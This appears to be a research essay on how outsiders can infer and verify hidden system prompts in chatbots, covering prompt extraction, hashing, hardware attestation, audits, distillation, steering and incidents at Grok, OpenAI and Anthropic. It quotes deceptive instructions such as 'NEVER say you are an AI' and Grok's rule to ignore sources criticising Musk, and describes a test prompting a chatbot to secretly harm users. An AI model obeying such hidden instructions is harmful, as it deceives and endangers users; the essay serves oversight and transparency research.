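A high overlap would be good evidence of accuracy if the collectors had extracted their texts independently, but one may have copied from the other, or both may have copied the same post.

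An AI model proposed labels for individual instructions, which annotators and then three experts reviewed. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed that it worked against users. Subject to the reservations above, 34 of the 88 prompts (39%) had at least one problematic instruction, such as "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." All but one had at least one instruction that protected users.

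Anthropic scored best, averaging 62.3 protective instructions and 0.1 problematic ones per product. However, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, and counting protective instructions favours companies that write long prompts. The human review makes a large bias less likely, but a second model from another company would have been a useful check.

Lin and colleagues admit that their sample probably over-represents products whose prompts are easy to extract. This bias may be modest, since most of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked prompt content. The choice of products probably matters more, because the sample is mostly general chatbots and coding tools and includes none from airlines, banks or shops. The 39% figure is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot like Norvale's.

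### What a match or a mismatch shows

If the text an investigator extracts matches the published prompt, the match is evidence that both are genuine, because a chatbot is unlikely to invent the same text that its developer published.

A match is even more convincing when the matching detail is arbitrary. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed the parent's request into the chatbot, it gave almost the same reply, including the axolotl. A model without that example in its input would rarely do this unless Anthropic had trained it on the example. Running the request through the API with no system prompt would help to rule that out. The axolotl is therefore strong evidence that the model received this part of the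 published prompt, but it doesn't show what else the model received.

Publication can also make a match between an extracted prompt and the published one less informative, because a chatbot with web search can find the published prompt and repeat it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison describes a user's report from July 2025 that Grok 4 Heavy, then xAI's most expensive version, refused to show its instructions. Another user got it to print some, but Willison noted that it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. The apparent refusal may not have been deliberate, since the website seems to have had trouble displaying text with markup tags.

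A mismatch is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes.

| Possible cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The company left something out | Instructions for Claude 4's tools, which leaked in May 2025 | Turn features off and see whether the extra text disappears |
| The prompt changed in between | Two copies of GPT-5's prompt, taken on different dates, that overlapped by only 26% | Extract again and compare dates |
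| Different chats get different versions | Claude with and without web search | Repeat with other accounts and settings |
| The extraction was faulty | A recovery of Claude Code's prompt that missed two whole sections | Test whether the chatbot follows the disputed sentence |
| The published record is wrong or late | A sentence in Grok's prompt in July 2025 | Ask the company, and look for archived copies |

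The first row comes from *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025), which compares the published prompts with leaked ones. Anthropic now says it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which makes gaps between the published and leaked prompts less surprising, though its statement doesn't mention tool instructions.

The last row is the clearest documented failure. After Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI attributed them partly to an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found no such sentence in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each prompt automatically on deployment. Earlier, Igor Babuschkin of xAI had written, in a post he later deleted, that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what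 it was asking Grok to do.

Such gaps limit what a reader can conclude when a suspicious sentence is missing from a published prompt, just as incomplete extraction limits what they can conclude when it is missing from a recovered one. If a real instruction had a 50% chance of appearing in the published part, its absence would give a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of there being no such instruction. If the company wanted to hide the instruction, the chance might be 5%, and the ratio would be only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

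### Arguments for and against disclosure

In a 2026 study of what users think of system prompts, Neumann and colleagues sorted the contents of official and leaked prompts into topics, then asked 109 people how they felt about the different kinds of instruction and how much they wanted to see or change. Participants cared most about privacy and freedom from bias. They overwhelmingly wanted transparency, but how much control they wanted depended on the kind of behaviour. Lin and colleagues report that nearly 90% of the study's participants favoured more transparency, with over 70% naming trust as the main reason.

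This is decent evidence that people like the idea of disclosure, but weaker evidence that they would use it, because agreeing with transparency in a survey is easy, while reading a 27,000-word prompt takes hours. Most users would not need to read it, though, because journalists, researchers and people like Willison can read the prompts and tell others about anything important. Disclosure could also stop users from blaming the model for behaviour that comes from the prompt, a confusion that Neumann and colleagues warn about.

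They also list legitimate reasons for secrecy. A company may want to protect its methods from competitors or make it harder for attackers to manipulate the chatbot. Users who know exactly where a safety rule ends can look for ways around it.

The strength of the security argument depends on whether secrecy works. The extraction experiments suggest that secrecy keeps the prompt from ordinary users but often fails against people who try to extract it, who are the people a company most wants to stop. Some current flagship models resisted nearly all attempts in the Nevan experiment, so secrecy may protect them better. Some text is also riskier to publish than the rest. For example, Anthropic's prompt warns Claude that users can add text and present it as Anthropic's, and publishing the exact wording of Anthropic's reminders would make them easier to fake.

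A company could address most of these concerns by publishing its instructions on politics, regulators, competitors and the user's interests, while withholding details of how it detects attacks. Readers would still have to trust the company's decision about what to withhold, so they would still want an outside check.

### What governments require

A July 2025 US executive order on what it called "woke AI" set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy, one of which concerns ideological neutrality. The order lets vendors show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, so a vendor can comply without disclosing its prompt.

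The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, has been writing a contract clause based partly on these principles. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. The June 2026 revision exempts language models built into common commercial products and adds protections for trade secrets, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision is also stricter in one respect. It would require contractors to ensure that their systems follow the principles, whereas the first draft required only commercial efforts to ensure this, as another firm explains in Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

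The clause was still a proposal when the comment period ended on 3 August 2026. Contractors could find it hard to comply with because they may depend on AI providers that have no contract with the government. If such a provider adds hidden text to its API, as OpenAI has done, the contractor may not know the full prompt.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most capable AI models requires companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, according to a measure quoted by the Future of Life Institute. Companies send this report to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish the prompt. Officials can therefore read a prompt that the public can't, but they also need a way to check that the company uses it.

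### Committing to a prompt in advance

A company can make its record harder to falsify by publishing a hash of each prompt when the prompt comes into use. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard algorithm, such as SHA-256, calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

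Suppose Norvale publishes a hash of its prompt on 1 March and keeps the prompt secret. In June, a court orders it to produce the prompt it used in March. Anyone who sees the text can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, Norvale has not edited the text since 1 March. The customer could also use the hash to check whether the contractor's leaked copy is authentic.

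A plain hash could help someone guess a missing part of Norvale's prompt. Someone who knew all but one sentence could try a million possible sentences on a laptop, probably in less than a minute, and see which one gave the right hash. Norvale can prevent this by adding a long random code to the prompt before hashing it, but then nobody can check a leaked copy until Norvale reveals the code.

If a prompt includes today's date, its hash changes every day, so the company should hash the template, with a placeholder for the date. Anthropic's published prompts already use such a placeholder. If Norvale published hashes for ten different prompts, it could later reveal only the most innocent one. To prevent this, it would need a numbered public log of every version, showing when each was used and for what share of users.

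Even a perfect log shows only that a text existed by a certain date. It does not show that the model received it.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can provide evidence of what software a server is running. In outline, the process has four steps.

1. The company publishes the server software, or has an auditor examine it, along with the hash of the software and the prompt template.
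2. When the server starts, the processor calculates a hash of what it has actually loaded.
3. A user's app sends a random number. The processor signs the number and the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The app checks the signature, compares the hash with the published one, and sends the user's message over an encrypted connection that only the attested software can read.

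The random number stops the company from replaying an old signature. The hash covers the prompt template and the code that assembles the input, so the user learns what the chatbot will receive in this conversation. A published hash alone cannot show this.

The guarantee depends on what the examined code does. If the software downloads extra instructions after it starts, the hash will still match even though the model receives a different prompt. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted a key. Attestation establishes what text the model received, but not whether a particular sentence changed its answers.

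### Inspection by an auditor

An auditor with access to a company's systems can examine claims that hashes and attestation do not settle, even if the company keeps the prompt private. She can test whether a suspicious sentence in the prompt caused a behavior by running the real model with and without it, and investigate who wrote it by reading the record of edits and approvals.

Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit prompts to independent auditors before deployment, and that prompts meeting a common standard receive a public certificate. But a company can edit a prompt minutes after the auditor approves it. A certificate would be more useful if it included the hash of the approved prompt and the company had to log the hash of every later version.

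### Checking replies against a reference model

An auditor may also want to know whether the logged prompt produced the logged replies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that could help, which repeats the calculation on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results token by token.

This is possible because the randomness in a chatbot's answers usually comes from a program that produces the same "random" numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. At each step, the model gives every possible token *i* a score ℓ(*i*). The program then adds a random number *g*(*i*), multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

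*z*(*i*) = ℓ(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*)

The verifier uses the same input and seed to calculate these totals. If *v* is the token with the highest total and *c* is the token that the provider actually returned, the divergence is

δ = *z*(*v*) − *z*(*c*)

It is zero when the tokens are the same. Suppose an auditor repeats one step of a Norvale reply at a temperature of 1, with the prompt Norvale claims to use.

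| Next token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "train" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "coach" | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The reply should have continued with "coach", but Norvale's chatbot wrote "train", so δ is 1.2. A hidden instruction that lowered the score for "coach" would explain this. Honest servers also produce small differences, because chips vary in how they round numbers. The verifier therefore averages δ over many tokens.

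In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The method detected a model with much lower-precision weights, with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. A second version, which compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens, but the provider has to supply those records. The controlled tests covered changes in precision, temperature, seed and sampling, not hidden prompts. A hidden prompt that changed the wording of a reply should also cause mismatches, but the method may not detect it as accurately.

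DiFR does not help the railway customer, because she would need the weights, the complete input and usually the seed. If Norvale used an open model, she could get the weights, and she might not need the seed if she could set the temperature to zero, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they checked companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. But Norvale's website doesn't let her set the temperature, and she would still need the prompt she is trying to find. With ChatGPT or Claude, only the company and any auditor it gives access to have the weights.

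In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to share them. This is a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct, which anyone can check without seeing the secret numbers used in it. Norvale could use one to prove that a model with a certain hash, given a prompt with a certain hash, produced a certain reply. But these proofs take a long time to produce. For Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took 803 seconds to prove a single step. At that rate, and at one step per token, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days.

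## Telling an inserted prompt from retraining, steering, retrieval or routing

Audits, attestation and cryptographic proofs all need the company's cooperation. Without it, an investigator has to infer the cause from the chatbot's behaviour, and a hidden prompt is only one of several possible causes of the same behaviour.

### Why replies alone cannot prove insertion

Suppose Norvale runs a model with weights *W* and a hidden prompt *p*, while another company runs a model with different weights *V* and no prompt. Nobody can tell the two chatbots apart from their replies if

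*P*(*y* | *p*, *x*; *W*) = *P*(*y* | *x*; *V*) for every message *x* and every reply *y*

Any set of replies is then equally probable under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and asking more questions would not change the investigator's odds.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proves a related result for software that adjusts a model's scores just before the model picks a token. Suppose a model would say "train" half the time and "coach" the other half, but Norvale wants "train" 90% of the time and "coach" 10%. The software can get exactly those shares by adding log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the score for "train" and log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, to the score for "coach". Retraining the model, or instructing the original model to favour trains, could produce the same shares without this adjustment. The method works for any target distribution that uses only tokens to which the original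 model gives some probability.

That proof covers one fixed context at a time, so it doesn't show that a single set of weights can replace a prompt for every message. But an exact replacement exists if *V* can include some extra numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, a prompt affects later tokens only through numbers that the model calculates from it once and then reuses. A company could save those numbers as a permanent part of the model and delete the text. The chatbot would reply to every message as before, and whether it had a hidden prompt or different weights would be a matter of definition.

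It is harder to get the same effect by changing only the existing weights. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that this is possible for a given token in a simple transformer block (one stage of the calculation). Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to complete models with the designs of Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The main step is short. At some point the model multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights *W*. If the list is *z* without the prompt and *z*′ with it, the change

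Δ*W* = *W*(*z*′ − *z*)*z*ᵀ / |*z*|²

makes the unprompted calculation give the prompted result, because (*W* + Δ*W*)*z* = *Wz*′.

For example, let *W* be the single row (2, 3), *z* be (1, 0) and *z*′ be (1, 1). The output is 2 without the prompt and 5 with it. The formula changes *W* to (5, 3), which gives 5 without the prompt. But another token, whose list is (0, 1), still gives 3 after the change, even if the prompt would have altered its output.

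Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recalculated the change for every token. Using 32-bit numbers, Gemma 3 1B then wrote the same Mars weather forecast without its prompt as with it. With less precise 16-bit numbers, 87.5% of the tokens matched, rising to 100% with a more stable formula. They note that this method does not produce a single permanent change that works for every question. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) averages the changes over many examples to get a reusable but approximate version.

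### Training a prompt into the weights

The practical way to replace a prompt is context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. In the basic form that *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes, the same language model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the prompt.

1. Give the teacher the prompt and a question, and record the probability of each possible next token in the answer.
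2. Give the student the question without the prompt.
3. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. Repeat this with many questions, then deploy the student without the prompt.

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, measured the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = sum over *y* of *P*(*y* | *p*, *x*; *W*) × log [*P*(*y* | *p*, *x*; *W*) / *P*(*y* | *x*; *V*)]

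*D* is zero when the distributions are identical. If the teacher outputs "train" 90% of the time and the student 50%, and both otherwise output "coach", *D* is 0.37.

Bhargava and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones, to reproduce a prompt's effect. Training often took as little as five minutes. The resulting models performed within 8% of the prompted model on following instructions and within 1.4% on six benchmarks. Stopping the training early gave a weaker version of the prompt's effect.

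A later method trains the student on answers it writes itself, so it learns to correct its mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to distil prompts for answering medical questions and for classifying harmful text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the paper's six combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Prompt distilled |
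|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful text | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 |

In all six, the distilled model outscored the prompted one, by between 4.3 and 13.6 points, so it is not an exact copy. An investigator who had both versions could tell them apart by asking enough questions.

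The railway customer has access to only one version, the chatbot on Norvale's website. To use the gap, she would need the original model and the exact prompt to work out how the prompted version should behave. Even then, a four-point gap might only mean that her copy of the prompt was slightly wrong.

The customer could also try giving the chatbot the suspected prompt herself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that in 8 of 14 set-ups, a distilled model became less accurate when given its original prompt. But Bhargava and colleagues found that their distilled models often improved when given theirs. To interpret the result, she would need to know how a model reacts to receiving the same prompt twice, which neither experiment was designed to measure.

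### What each rival cause predicts

Fine-tuning, including distillation, adds nothing to the model's input. The behaviour it produces usually arrives with a new version of the model, appears in every product that uses that version and persists when the system prompt changes.

Steering changes the model's internal calculations while it runs. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic found a combination of neurons, called a feature, in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. Anthropic strengthened this feature and let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* states that the company used neither a system prompt nor traditional fine-tuning.

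A simple form of steering adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers *v* to the model's internal state *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. One way to find *v* is to run many examples with and without a prompt and average the difference in the internal state. *Transmuting prompts into weights* derives this average as the best single approximation to part of the prompt's effect. A company could therefore turn a written instruction into a steering vector and then remove the text.

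Retrieval also adds text to the input, but only when a question leads the software to fetch documents. Its effect on the answers should therefore depend on the subject and change when somebody edits the documents. An output filter usually leaves most answers alone and replaces a few with a standard notice.

Routing sends some requests to a different model or server, so users may get different answers to the same question. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. The fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine load-balancing change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. After one request reached a wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while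 others saw none. If 0.8% of new chats went wrong at random, an investigator who opened 50 would have a 67% chance of never encountering the fault.

The other two problems were faults in the software that runs the model. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions. The other could remove the most likely token from consideration, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Such faults tend to produce erratic errors rather than a consistent slant.

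The table summarises what an investigator should usually expect from each cause, assuming that the token counts are accurate.

| Cause | Sudden onset and reversal | Confined to one interface | Persists under a different system prompt | Unexplained input tokens | Verbatim recovery of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | Common | Common | Only if the provider keeps its own text | Yes | Often possible |
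| Fine-tuning | Possible | Possible | Usually | No | Only of text used in training |
| Steering | Common | Common | Usually | No | No |
| Retrieved documents | Common | Common | If retrieval stays on | Yes, varying with the question | Often possible |
| Routing to another model | Common | Common | If the route stays the same | Possible, from a different tokenizer | Only of that model's own prompt |
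| Output filter | Common | Common | Usually | No | Only of the standard notice |
| Serving fault | Common | Common | Usually | No | No |

### How each sign can mislead

The first two signs, that the behavior starts suddenly and that it appears in only one interface, fit a hidden prompt but do little to rule out the alternatives. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's coding agent and related products to three separate changes.

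| Change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| A system prompt line limiting the length of the model's messages | 16 April | 20 April |

All three began and ended on definite dates and left the API unaffected. Only one was a change to the system prompt, and an investigator could not have identified it from these two signs alone.

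Once a company has prepared a steered or fine-tuned model, it can also switch it on in one product within minutes. Users could reach Golden Gate Claude, a steered model, by clicking a logo on one website, and it disappeared a day later. Adapters allow the same quick switch for fine-tuned models. The test by Chauvin and colleagues would not tell these causes apart, because they designed it to detect a change whatever its cause.

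Testing whether a behaviour persists under a different system prompt is more informative, but not conclusive. Some providers add text even when the developer supplies a prompt, as OpenAI did with the date for GPT-5, so a behaviour that persists may still come from hidden text. Training can also produce a behaviour that disappears when the prompt changes, because a company can train a model to act in a certain way only when a particular prompt is present. On a public website, the investigator can't replace the system prompt.

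If the token count is reliable, unexplained tokens are good evidence against pure fine-tuning or steering. However, they could come from retrieved documents, tool descriptions or memory rather than a system prompt.

Even verbatim recovery does not prove that a text is in the system prompt, because a model can also recite text from its training. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to extract the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 when it gave him a document about Claude's character. He regenerated the reply ten times and got the same text, apart from one missing parenthetical remark. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, reports that the document was 14,000 tokens long and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed it was real. The document was not part of the system prompt, but Anthropic had trained the model on it.

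The ten replies were excellent evidence that the model was reproducing stored text instead of improvising, but no evidence of whether that text was in a prompt or learned in training, since either would produce matching copies. Asking the same question through the API without a system prompt would have helped, as would checking the token count. If a reliable count shows 50 input tokens, the input can't contain a 14,000-token document. Anthropic later published the full document, which is more than ten times as long as its published prompt for Opus 4.5, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026).

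A model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence for any of these causes. The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other answer, and its input contains no record of its training or steering. When users asked Golden Gate Claude about its appearance, it was likely to say that it looked like the bridge, so the steering also affected how it described itself. A model with a hidden prompt has text it can quote, but even an accurate quotation doesn't show that the instruction produced the answer.

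### OpenAI's goblins

In April 2026, users noticed that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instructed GPT-5.5 never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports. OpenAI's models had been mentioning goblins a lot. Someone who knew only about the instruction and the mentions might have suspected that the prompt was causing them.

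The habit came first, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This option used a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per reply, that is

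(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) = 78

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

An outsider with these figures could reasonably have blamed the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI agrees that the prompt partly explained the style, but found a deeper cause in training. The reward used to teach the personality gave high scores to playful answers. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them.

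OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training data helped spread the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, yet GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. Employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added the instruction to suppress it.

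A system prompt helped create the habit during training, and the habit persisted without the prompt. The instruction that users found in Codex was a later attempt to fix the habit. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's training data, and the account does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The order of events is still strong evidence that the Codex instruction didn't start the habit, since OpenAI added it in response.

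One outsider tried to find the cause before OpenAI published its account. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes short tests of five GPT models through the API, both with no system prompt and with the Codex prompt. These are some of the results, each out of ten replies.

| Test | Model | No system prompt | Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "goblin" as favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n" | GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0 |
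| The same | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Names "goblin" as a creature starting with "G" | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Calls goblins "good" instead of "bad" | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 10 |

The post tentatively attributed the goblins to a tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out, rather than to training, because GPT-5.5 produced none in these tests. OpenAI's account supports the link with a persona but contradicts the post on training. The tests could have missed the habit because most asked for a single word, whereas it appeared in metaphors in ordinary replies. Ten replies without a goblin are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

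The tests also compared the whole Codex prompt with no prompt, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the instruction about goblins. The prompt changed GPT-5.5's verdict on goblins from "bad" to "good" every time, but a different line may have caused this. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex with only the goblin lines removed. Outsiders can use it to run a much better test, because Codex keeps its instructions on the user's computer. That test would show how the instruction affects GPT-5.5's replies, but not where the habit came from.

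An instruction that forbids a behaviour is usually evidence that the prompt doesn't cause it, because if another line in the prompt were responsible, the company could delete that line. Suppose a company adds a ban in 20% of cases where training caused an unwanted habit, but in only 2% of those where its own prompt did. Finding a ban then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.20, or 0.1, for the prompt over training as the cause. These percentages are guesses, but the ratio would be above 1 only if companies were more likely to add bans when their own prompts were at fault.

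An instruction can also cause a behaviour that its wording doesn't mention. Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code's prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. Combined with other prompt changes, the limits made the agent worse at coding, although the prompt contained no instruction to write bad code. Anthropic missed the problem in several weeks of testing, then found it by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

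### Which assumptions allow an inference to a prompt

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* argues that if two systems give identical distributions of replies, an investigator needs something other than replies to tell them apart. This could be inside access, a trusted run of the model for comparison, attestation or further assumptions. Outsiders mostly have to rely on assumptions, so they should state them.

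The most useful assumption is that the product and the API run the same weights, with no adapter or steering on either. If the settings, tools, documents and filters also match, any remaining difference in behavior must come from the rest of the input. Adding the suspected prompt to the API and then removing it can then support the claim that the prompt causes the difference, if the copy of the prompt is accurate. A fixed version name makes the first assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

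Inferring an inserted prompt takes fewer assumptions when the chatbot gives details that its weights couldn't contain, such as today's date or a notice written after the model's release. A memory feature or a retrieved document could still have supplied them.

Writing a sentence in a prompt is easier than training an adapter or building a steering vector, so it is reasonable to give a prompt higher initial odds when a small product's behaviour changes overnight. This reasoning is weaker for a large AI company, which already has the tools for the other methods.

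An investigator can also assume that the truth is on a short list. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) takes this approach, using a base model, which is a language model before the training that turns it into a chatbot. The experiment gave a chatbot a hidden prompt to harm users secretly while appearing helpful, and it wrote answers that looked ordinary. The base model then scored how likely each answer was under two descriptions of its writer, one who secretly wants to harm the user and one who is neutral. The total over *n* answers is

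Λ = sum over *i* of [log *P*(answer *i* | harmful) − log *P*(answer *i* | neutral)]

A small difference in each answer can add up. If 30 answers favour the harmful description by 0.1 on average, Λ is 3, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of *e*³, or about 20. Using 30 answers, the method distinguished the chatbot with the hidden prompt from one that had no system prompt, achieving an AUC of 0.94.

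This is a promising way to choose between suspected instructions, but it cannot distinguish a hidden prompt from the same aim trained into the weights if both produce the same distribution of answers, because Λ would then have the same distribution too. The method also cannot identify an instruction that is not on the list.

### Combining signs that are not independent

An investigator who finds several signs of a hidden prompt can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios unless the signs are independent. If they are not, then after observing sign *A* she should update on sign *B* with

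*P*(*B* | *A*, new prompt) / *P*(*B* | *A*, no new prompt)

Suppose Norvale's chatbot changes overnight, but only on the website, and changes back after customers complain. A customer gives a 50% chance that Norvale edited the prompt, 25% that it changed something else on the website, such as the documents or a steering vector, and 25% that it updated the model generally. She estimates how often each cause would produce each sign, and assumes that the signs are independent once the cause is known.

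| Cause | Starts overnight | Affects only the website | Ends after complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Other change to the website | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| General model update | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Without an edited prompt, the other two causes are equally likely, so the average rates for the three signs are 55%, 50% and 35%. If she treats the signs as independent, she gets

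(0.90/0.55) × (0.90/0.50) × (0.60/0.35) = 5.0

and raises her probability from 50% to 83%. But this is wrong, because a change to the website tends to produce all three signs together. The correct method is to multiply the rates within each cause and only then average over the causes:

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6) / (½ × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.486 / 0.244 = 2.0

Her probability should therefore be 67%. More signs of this kind would hardly change it, because the ones she has already almost rule out a general update, and such signs are equally likely under the two remaining explanations. The combined ratio cannot go above 2, however many she collects.

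She needs a sign that distinguishes an edited prompt from other changes to the website. Suppose the token count for a fixed question has risen by 30. She would expect that rise 90% of the time after this kind of edit and 30% of the time after another change to the website. Seeing it therefore triples her odds that the prompt was edited, from 2 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

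## The Grok incidents and what outsiders could establish

Investigators of hidden prompts seldom learn whether they were right. Grok is unusual because its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, has explained several of the chatbot's failures, so we can compare what outsiders inferred with what the company later confirmed. People can use Grok through a website and apps, or tag its account on the social network X to get a public reply. The account and the apps can have different prompts.

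### February 2025: an instruction about Musk and Trump

In the week that xAI released Grok 3, the chatbot often named Musk when users asked who spread the most misinformation. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users turned on "Think", a setting that displays the model's reasoning, and saw references to an explicit instruction not to mention Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch reported reproducing this once (*Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions*, 2025). By Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again.

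Users also got Grok to print the instruction, which was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". One of them, Wyatt Walls, located it in the part of the prompt that deals with search results, according to Latin Times (2025). Grok's displayed reasoning reflected a real instruction but overstated it, because a model could ignore those sources and still name Musk.

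This was good evidence for the content claim. The sentence was oddly specific, and Grok had referred to a similar rule in its reasoning about a question that wasn't about instructions. xAI had also used the prompt for a similar purpose days earlier. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the company added an instruction to stop Grok commenting on who deserved the death penalty after it named Trump. The main weakness is that Grok can search X, where screenshots of the sentence were spreading, so some later copies may have come from earlier ones.

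The evidence that the instruction changed Grok's answers was weaker. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, describes an archived conversation in which Grok disclosed the instruction but still called Musk "a notable contender", after explaining that it lacked current data. The instruction may have made the answer more cautious by removing sources, but no outsider is known to have compared answers with and without it.

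Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, then confirmed that the instruction was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, that xAI removed it once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. Babuschkin also said the employee had come from OpenAI. Euronews asked xAI to corroborate this and had received no answer when it published Jones's article. Babuschkin's posts were the only evidence outsiders had about who wrote the instruction.

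In April, The Decoder found that Grok had changed its answer again. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now replied that it was hard to identify the biggest spreader of misinformation, even when the question was rephrased. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI maintained the prompt had not changed, and suggests that the company may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output probabilities. Because both models changed in the same way, a change in a component they shared, such as the search results, is at least as likely. The evidence supports the claim that Grok's behavior changed, but it does not establish the cause.

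### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a user asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph about attacks on farmers (Fortune, 2025). NBC News found more than 20 such replies, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot short circuits with white genocide rants*. The behaviour stopped within hours.

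Outsiders could establish the difference claim without a statistical test. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the strange replies also came from Grok's X account. This suggested a change to that product and not to every version of Grok.

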